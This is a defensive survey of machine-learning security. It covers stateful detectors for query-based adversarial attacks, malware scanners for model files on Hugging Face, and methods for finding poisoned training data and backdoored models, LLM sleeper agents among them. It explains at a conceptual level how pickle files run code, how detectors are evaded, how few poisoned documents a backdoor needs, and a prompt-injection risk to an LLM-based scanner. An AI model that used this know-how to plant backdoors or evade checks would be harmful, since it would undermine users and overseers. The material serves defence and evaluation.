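In another test, the researchers mixed attack queries with unrelated photos and camera stills. On ImageNet, 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were harmless, compared with 6% for the new detector. Lee and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but the figures are shares of flagged queries, so precision was 58% for Blacklight and 94% for the new detector.

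They also shuffled the stills before this test, which removes any natural drift in the scores. On a real camera, the scores might shift steadily as the sun sets or a car approaches. The 100 sequences in the earlier test kept their order, so that result is more reassuring. But each sequence had only 50 frames, and a company with cameras would want to try the detector on several full days of footage.

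### Attackers who know about the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that adaptive attacks could raise the success rate against four stateful detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. The four included Blacklight and a detector that protects a malware classifier.

Several groups have since proposed detectors meant to withstand such attacks. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. Attack queries form a tree, with a cluster of attempts around each step, while honest queries form no clear pattern. The paper reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against its detector, which had a false alarm rate of 0.04%, and 77.63% against Blacklight.

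In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger encoder and report detecting seven attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries. They also suggest a gentler response, in which the service repeats its earlier answer when a new query closely matches a previous one. The attacker learns nothing new, and a customer who uploads the same photo twice gets a normal reply. This seems better than refusing the query or closing the account, at least where two similar images should get the same answer.

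Park and colleagues look at how the queries change from one to the next. Suppose an attacker sends the same photo three times with different random noise, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The first change is u₂ − u₁ and the second is u₃ − u₂. Random noise vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is predictable:

cos = (u₂ − u₁)·(u₃ − u₂) / (|u₂ − u₁| |u₃ − u₂|) ≈ −|u|² / (√2|u| × √2|u|) = −1/2

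For HopSkipJump, most values fall at −0.5, 1 and −1, while those for unrelated photos are widely scattered. A small neural network uses the last 256 values to detect whether an attack is under way. It detected each of six attacks at least 99.4% of the time on two datasets. However, collecting 256 values takes 258 queries in the right order, so a fast attack could finish first. Splitting the queries between accounts would probably also hinder a detector that follows each account separately.

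Lee and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against the first stage of their detector, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had beaten it. Lee and colleagues' attacks were probably weaker than Feng and colleagues', which makes the result for the new detector less convincing. On ImageNet, the same attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time.

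New attacks keep appearing too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a paper from January 2026, reports an attack that Blacklight never flagged, although it flagged at least 95% of the runs of rival attacks. Blacklight is more than six years old, so this result is weak evidence about newer detectors. The figures for the newer detectors come from their own developers, and Blacklight's record is a good reason to wait until others have tried to break those detectors.

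### Evasion without a trail of queries

An attacker can avoid sending a run of similar queries by training a substitute, a separate model for the same task. The attacker alters an image until it fools the substitute and then sends only the finished image to the real service. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

Chen and colleagues measured how often altered images carried over from one CIFAR-10 model to another. Between 59% and 74% carried over, depending on the method, when the attacker would accept any wrong label, and 19% when the attacker wanted a specific one. A stateful detector can't catch these attacks because it has no series of queries to compare. Adversarial training made the model more robust. Afterward, only 14% to 16% of the images aimed at any wrong label fooled it, about the same as its error rate on ordinary images. But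 the training had raised that ordinary error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%, a serious drawback for most businesses.

The approach also applies outside image recognition. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies attacks of this kind on a malware detector in real use. Skylight's researchers similarly prepared their bypass of Cylance on their own copy of the model.

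An attacker can test stickers for a road sign at home with a camera and a substitute model, without querying the car's model. When a car drives past the sign, its camera captures dozens of near-identical frames whether or not the sign has stickers, so a detector can't use the similarity between frames to identify the attack.

Some attackers don't need to alter a particular image. Chen and colleagues point out that if a classifier is right 92% of the time, someone who tries unrelated photos can expect a mistake after about 13 tries. A spammer with a thousand different messages may likewise be satisfied if a few get through.

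### How often attackers do this

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of evasion in practice. The researchers came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. Their evidence includes the 100 altered phishing pages from the first section and an analysis of the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

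The 100 pages are real attacks, which makes them more useful than another laboratory test. But they came only from samples the detector had marked as uncertain. Pages that fooled it completely would not be among them, so the sample can't show how common successful evasion is. A finished page also doesn't show how many versions its maker tried first.

Two later papers on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, repeat that Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacker who used gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite that work, so the three papers shouldn't count as separate findings. The 2026 paper adds that outsiders normally can't query an intrusion detector, so the most practical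 attacks make simple changes without querying it.

Public lists of incidents should also be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. But ATLAS also contains real crimes, such as the attack on a tax authority's facial-recognition system, so criminals can profit from fooling a model.

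Real attackers probably rarely run long query searches, because blurring a logo is much easier than sending 10,000 images. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a company that doesn't record queries would never notice such a search, and an image prepared on a substitute model would look like an ordinary mistake.

A stateful detector needs few resources to run and could still be worth having where attackers can reach a model only through queries and gain from altering one specific input, as with identity checks. It could also catch cruder trial and error, since repeatedly editing and resubmitting the same image also produces a run of similar queries. It would have caught the makers of the 100 phishing pages only if they had tested many similar drafts on the detector itself.

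## Scanning shared model files for malicious code on Hugging Face

The monitors described so far start working once a model is answering queries, but a malicious model file can do damage earlier, when a program opens it. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site hosts over 2.1 million models. Code hidden in one of these files runs with the same access as the program that loads it, so it could steal passwords before anyone queries the model. A query monitor would miss this, which is a good reason for vendors such as HiddenLayer to sell file scanners as well.

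### How opening a model can run code

PyTorch, one of the most popular tools for building models, saves them by default with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. Most put numbers and text in place, but some import functions from Python's libraries and others call those functions.

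Suppose a file imports Python's "print" function and calls it with the word "hello". Anyone who opens the file will see "hello" on the screen. An attacker can replace "print" with a function that runs commands on the computer. Python can't ignore function calls in these files, because many harmless models need them to rebuild their parts.

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores the weights as plain numbers and has no instruction for calling a function. The user's software has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues point out that formats like this shift the trust problem. Someone who downloads safe weights but runs a stranger's Python code to build the model gains little protection.

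Pickle is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (project folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other formats that can carry code.

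### How scanners decide

The simplest scanners compare a file with signatures, which are known features of malware. Hugging Face uses the antivirus program ClamAV for this, but says ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks.

Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check which functions the file imports. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of allowed ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, combines the two. A forbidden list misses any dangerous function its maintainers didn't think of, while an allowed list flags every unusual but harmless one.

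Some functions, such as `getattr`, don't belong on either list. `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images, uses it to rebuild one of its components, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. A scanner that checks only the function's name will either flag the harmless use or miss the malicious one.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how the file uses each function. It steps through the instructions, replacing each risky call with a placeholder, and records what each function would have received and what would have happened to the result. It then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by 89% on average, and uses a language model to check whether the rest looks like ordinary rebuilding of the model.

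How well DITTO detects malicious files depends heavily on the language model it uses. The default, a DeepSeek model, caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' test, while GPT-4.1-nano missed 24. The language model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so prompt injection is possible. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but a determined attacker would try many versions.

A scanner can also load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little harm, and record what happens. But loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls (requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network), which makes malicious behaviour hard to pick out. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a tool that marks the calls that come from loading or running the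 model and follows them into any other programs the model starts. It then compares the calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

In one pattern, the model reads a private key, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Reading the key doesn't raise an alert by itself, because harmless software sometimes accesses sensitive files. For some patterns, ModelShield also checks that the number of bytes sent roughly matches the number read.

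A sandbox can only catch what code does during the test, so it may miss code that waits for a certain date. Sandboxing is also slow. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, while the four file-reading scanners in the same test each took less than 2.5 seconds. One copy of ModelShield could check about 4,856 models a day and would need more than a year to check all 2.1 million on Hugging Face, although a large site could run many copies.

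### What a Hugging Face user sees

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans files whenever someone uploads a change and shows a warning if it finds an unsafe file in a repository. It added Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, in October 2024 and one from the software company JFrog in March 2025. That August, Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on the site. In October, VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many antivirus programs, added its own scans. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

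When the scanners disagree, Hugging Face shows the most severe label. Digregorio and colleagues tested this in 2025, with the site's permission, by uploading 11 files, seven of them malicious. Six exploited flaws that the researchers had found in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models. The developers of both tools have since fixed the flaws.

| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
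| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two harmless Keras models with embedded code | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras model with embedded code | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras model using a newly found flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Two malicious Skops models | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files got the label "Unsafe", two got "Safe", and one got no label because JFrog's scan never finished. ClamAV and PickleScan flagged none of them. PickleScan skipped a malicious pickle file because of its file name.

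Showing the most severe label lets one scanner catch what another misses, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. The Skops result is worse because users saw "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format, which Hugging Face had introduced as a secure alternative to pickle. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. In the researchers' survey, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said that using a site with scanners would make them more comfortable, so a wrong "Safe" label could do harm.

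The companies also disagree about what counts as a threat. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says the company's scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog tries to work out what the code does. JFrog (2025) criticised other scanners for flagging every Keras model with embedded code. In Digregorio and colleagues' test, however, JFrog's scanner gave harmless models of this kind a harsher label than Protect AI's did.

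Hugging Face responds to an alert only with a warning. Protect AI and JFrog sell products that can block a flagged model before it reaches a company's systems.

### Many alerts and few attacks

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. The company also flags harmless code, so these figures aren't counts of attacks. JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them false alarms.

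JFrog has an interest in making other scanners look bad, but independent evidence supports its findings. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues examined, 8,859 had a scan result from Hugging Face. The site marked 21 as unsafe, and the researchers found all 21 harmless. Another 2,998, about a third of those scanned, had a "caution" label, and warnings this common are likely to cause alert fatigue.

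Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, where the rate was about one in 2,600. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been researchers' experiments. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports a similar case, in which the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

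Still, one of Ali and Case's two examples gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. The file was supposed to hold a language model with about 300 MB of weights but was only 10 kB, so even a crude size check could have raised suspicion.

Four file-reading scanners together flagged 565 models in a subset of 10,000. The researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious. Precision was 1.4%, so an analyst would have had to open about 70 alerts for each malicious model. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

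### Why the measured error rates disagree

Both teams also compared scanners on files already known to be malicious or harmless. Ali and Case used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from the study *PickleBall* (2025). Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, including nearly all of those Ali and Case used.

| Tool | How it decides | Detection rate (Ali and Case) | False alarm rate (Ali and Case) | Detection rate (Qin and colleagues) | False alarm rate (Qin and colleagues) |
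| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% |
| Fickling | Allowed functions | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and known flaws | 98% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PickleBall | Allowed functions for each software library | 100% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
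| DynaHug | Sandbox and a model of normal behaviour | 100% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Sandbox and behaviour patterns | 56% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

Qin and colleagues' rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't process. This flatters ModelScan, which failed on about a fifth of them.

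Fickling caught two of 84 malicious files in one test and all but one of those it could process in the other. Ali and Case attribute the low result to crashes and unsupported formats, but Fickling also flagged every harmless file, which suggests a problem with how they ran or scored it. In their own scan of 10,000 models, Fickling and three other tools together flagged less than 6%.

On the harmless models both teams used, Qin and colleagues' figures imply that PickleScan raised about 95 false alarms, while Ali and Case counted 16. The teams may have differed on whether a mild warning counts as an alert. A buyer comparing false alarm rates would need to know how mild warnings were counted, because that choice can apparently change the rate severalfold.

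ModelShield detected 47 of the 84 files labelled malicious (56%), but many of those it missed were harmless in practice. Of the 37 missed files, 23 ran without doing anything ModelShield classed as malicious (16 only printed a message), four were broken and one contained no attack. Excluding these 28 files raises the detection rate to 84%. The other nine are more worrying because they needed Windows or extra software that the sandbox lacked, and might have worked on a victim's computer.

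Attackers can also try a file on the free scanners before uploading it. Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of hiding malicious behaviour, and the four file-reading scanners caught between 9 and 19 of them. ModelShield caught all 29, because hiding the code doesn't change what it does when it runs. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) also found that scanners on model-sharing sites miss some attacks that misuse the ordinary functions of machine-learning software. The results for ModelShield and DITTO come from their own developers, and nobody else appears to have tried to break either tool yet.

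### A clean file can hold a poisoned model

A poisoned model doesn't need any malicious code. Gu and colleagues' backdoored image classifier stored its response to the attacker's patch in its weights, which are ordinary numbers. A scanner might find 0.0132 where a clean model would have 0.0127, but it couldn't detect that anything was wrong. Converting the file to safetensors would copy the poisoned numbers.

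Loading a model in a sandbox doesn't reveal a backdoor that makes it misclassify images containing an attacker's patch. ModelShield tests image models on a random image, which almost certainly lacks the patch. Even with the patch, the model would only return the wrong class, without opening a file or making a network connection. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model's weights or outputs.

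Qin and colleagues state that their scanner addresses attacks that occur while a model is loading, and they list poisoned training data as a separate risk. Vendors tend to distinguish the two less clearly. VirusTotal mentions "data poisoning and hidden backdoors" when explaining why its work with Hugging Face is needed, but the tools it describes examine code and file formats.

JFrog also mentions poisoned datasets and backdoors that give a fixed answer to a trigger. It says its scanner tries to detect code that runs when a model is loaded or used, and "architectural backdoors", which Protect AI also checks for. Architectural backdoors are extra parts in a model's structure, such as a branch that detects a trigger and changes the answer. Some file formats store the structure as a list of operations, which a scanner can search for these parts. A backdoor learned from poisoned data can leave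 the structure unchanged.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, which shows who a file came from. A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering with the training data, because a publisher could unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it.

"Backdoor" also has an older meaning in security, a hidden way into a computer, and Ali and Case use it for model files that change system settings to keep an attacker's access. So a buyer who reads that a scanner finds "backdoored models" has reason to ask whether it has ever found a model whose only fault was in its weights.

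## Testing for poisoned data and backdoored models

A file scanner can't detect a backdoor that exists only in a model's weights, but other tests might. A defender can screen the training data, examine the finished model, or monitor the model's internal activity while people use it. The choice depends mostly on what the defender can access. A company that trains its own model has the data, one that downloads a model usually has only the weights, and a customer who uses a model through an online interface has neither.

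Backdoors have become more dangerous now that models write and run code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

### Screening the training data

An attacker might try to backdoor a classifier by adding a yellow patch to pictures of stop signs and labeling them "speed limit". For the backdoor to work, the patch has to leave a strong trace in the numbers the classifier computes. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry used this trace to find poisoned examples, a method they called spectral signatures.

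The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. For every image with a given label, the defender records the model's representation, which is the list of numbers it computes shortly before choosing a label, and subtracts the average for that label. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the direction in which these centred lists vary most, the top singular vector. An image's score is its squared position along that direction:

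score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

Here r is the image's representation, r̄ is the average and v is the top singular vector.

In a made-up example, ten images have the label "speed limit", and the model represents each with two numbers. The first number is 4 for half of the images and 6 for the other half. The second is 0 for the eight clean images and 10 for the two poisoned ones, so its average is 2. The second number varies far more than the first, so v points along the second number's axis. Each clean image scores (0 − 2)² = 4, and each poisoned one scores (10 − 2)² = 64.

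The defender then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many images as the attacker could have added, so the defender needs a rough upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

The method works poorly when poison is rare. If a share p of the images is poisoned and the patch moves them a distance d from the clean ones, they add p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. With d = 10, a 5% share adds 4.75, but a 0.1% share adds only about 0.1. Ordinary differences between images, such as day and night, could easily add more than that, and the top singular vector would then reflect those differences instead of the poison.

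Poisoning can work even when far less than 0.1% of a language model's training data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers, who included staff of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model at every size. Their main backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and subtler behaviour might take more documents. But they saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

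If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain 260 million of them, and 250 poisoned documents would make up about one in a million. A screen with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would flag 26,000 harmless documents. These false alarms matter little, because the developer can delete every flagged document without reading it. Even losing 1% of the data would probably be acceptable.

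Missed documents are the bigger problem, because an attacker can publish more to make up for the ones the screen catches. If an attack needs 250 documents and the screen catches 90%, the attacker can publish 2,500 so that about 250 get through. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large training sets harder to poison.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting a fixed set of poisoned examples with clean ones can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German, and the training examples were lists of numbers. A model fine-tuned only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost absent when all the examples were poisoned.

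The paper suggests that a model needs a contrast to learn what the trigger does. If every example contains the trigger, the model may link the behaviour to the task of listing numbers instead. Adding clean lists, which contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour, rules out that link. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and it was weaker but still present with unrelated data. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a working backdoor by mixing the dataset with similar clean data.

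Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. An attacker with access to the weights can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that does this through small changes to a model, without retraining it.

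### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, needs the model's weights and a few clean images, but not the training data. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to any image. In a backdoored model, the attacker's label should need an unusually small change, because the model has already learned to give that label to images containing the patch.

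The search adjusts a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image x. It minimises

loss(model((1 − m)·x + m·p), label) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the chosen label. The second term grows with the size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the ten masks cover 82, 75, 91, 88, 79, 85, 12, 94, 80 and 86 pixels. The median size is 83.5 pixels. The median distance from it is 4.5, which a standard factor of 1.4826 scales to 6.7. The 12-pixel mask lies 71.5 pixels from the median, so its anomaly score is 71.5 / 6.7, or about 10.7. Neural Cleanse flags unusually small masks that score above 2, so it flags only this one.

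An attacker can avoid this test by designing a different trigger. The patch might work only on stop signs, so that no small change moves every image to the target label. A colour filter over the whole photo also defeats a search for small masks. And a language model has no short list of labels to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token outputs.

### A sealed test with 19,264 models

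IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop and test backdoor detectors. Work began in 2020, and NIST led the tests. The programme concentrated on finished models and mostly did not cover screening training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

The test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For the early image rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street photos, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels of those signs. Some polygons triggered the backdoor only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. To make a polygon work only on stop signs, for example, the teams could also add it to other signs but keep their correct labels. In text models, the triggers were words or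 phrases. In some object detectors, a patch made the detector miss the object it was attached to.

Other models were malware detectors. One examined PDF files using 135 features, and the team set between 3 and 30 of them to fixed values in some harmless files. The labels stayed correct, so checking them would have revealed no mistakes, but the model could still learn to treat those values as a sign that a file was safe.

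Research teams received some of the models for practice and submitted their detectors as software. NIST used machines cut off from the internet to run the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Each detector had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

NIST first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and avoiding extreme values. The programme later switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC for trigger reconstruction in 17 of the rounds.

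| Type of model | Models in each sealed test | Best AUC in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text analysis, such as sentiment or summaries | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 144 to 185 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 238 to 296 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detector | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifier | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

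Half of the test models had backdoors, so the figures look better than they would for a company checking downloaded models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would catch about 41% of the backdoored ones. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 4% of the models it flagged would actually have one.

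Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. One team's detector did well on the third image round but poorly on the second and fourth. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as learning rate and training length. Moving a method from images to text took a lot of extra work.

Clean models caused false alarms too. A classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and then respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". An attacker might be able to exploit them, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness. But this doesn't mean anybody tampered with the model.

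The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. In a later experiment, software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University took four detectors that had scored 1.00 and tested them on 12 other models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times, so any future test should include models with weak backdoors.

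The programme also examined model weights without running the models. This was fast but worked best on small models, because the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint in large ones. Trigger reconstruction was slower and arguably more successful overall. According to the final report, however, traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models, because they have so many possible inputs and triggers can be based on ideas or context.

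### Making a language model reveal its poison

A scanner from Microsoft, described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoids much of that search by using what language models memorise from their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models often repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 combinations of settings that affect how the model picks its words. The outputs often include a poisoned example containing the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep appearing in the largest group.

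Next, it cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of ordinary questions. It calculates

L = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low L means that the piece behaves like a trigger.

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger while it processes the question. For real triggers this is low, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. The entropy term measures uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.24 bits if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers entropy in this way. The divergence term measures how likely the model's usual answer still is after the candidate. After a real trigger, that answer should be very unlikely.

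Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest L and flags the model if any of them sharply changes the model's answers. Part of a trigger is often enough to work, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated an insulting sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 10% false positive rate would have about a one-in-four chance of the same result.

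The researchers also compared their scanner with two earlier ones on the models with the fixed insult. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan gives a model examples of a dummy backdoor in its prompt and checks how readily it copies them. This method requires knowing what the real backdoor does.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
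| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't quite fit the number of copies. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include a clean model. This wouldn't change the ranking much.

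A bigger weakness is that the test covers only two backdoors. The 41 models all had the same trigger and reply, and the other six shared another trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an interface.

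A trigger based on a topic may not leak in the same way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step could fail when the model has no fixed phrase to repeat.

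Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Checking small add-on files

Many developers adapt a language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is a table of weights in the original model, the adapted model uses

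W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. With a LoRA rank of 16, B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. People share adapters online and often merge them into a model after only a quick test.

An adapter can contain a backdoor despite its small size. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them.

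Researchers have also tested adapters without running any model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calculates statistics from the changes an adapter makes to a model's attention weights. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used 400 harmless adapters to learn what is normal and made 100 poisoned ones. They report that the detector cleanly separated harmless adapters from poisoned ones for all three models.

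This is an easier problem than TrojAI's, because the adapter isolates the change to a known model. A site that hosts adapters could check each new upload with little computation. However, it would need a separate collection of harmless adapters for every base model, and an adapter for an unusual but legitimate task might look abnormal. An attacker who can download the detector could also train an adapter to produce normal statistics.

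### Watching for the trigger at run time

A monitor can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model is running. STRIP, an early method for images, blends each incoming picture with several unrelated ones and checks how the model labels the blends. If the picture is ordinary, the labels should vary. If they stay the same, the picture may contain a trigger that overrides everything else in the blends.

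For language models, researchers can train a probe, a simple test on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic built one from pairs of short dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, but one continues with "yes" and the other with "no". Subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction, d. For each new prompt, the monitor then calculates

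score = a · d

where a is the model's activations just before it answers. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alert.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the monitor needs access to the model's activations. An AI company could therefore run the monitor on its own service, but a customer could not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes reached an AUC above 99% on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose. It cautions that the result may not hold for other kinds of model or for a backdoor that an attacker trained to avoid a known probe.

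*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, whose backdoors made them continue English text in French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers identified these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender usually can't do. They also found that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

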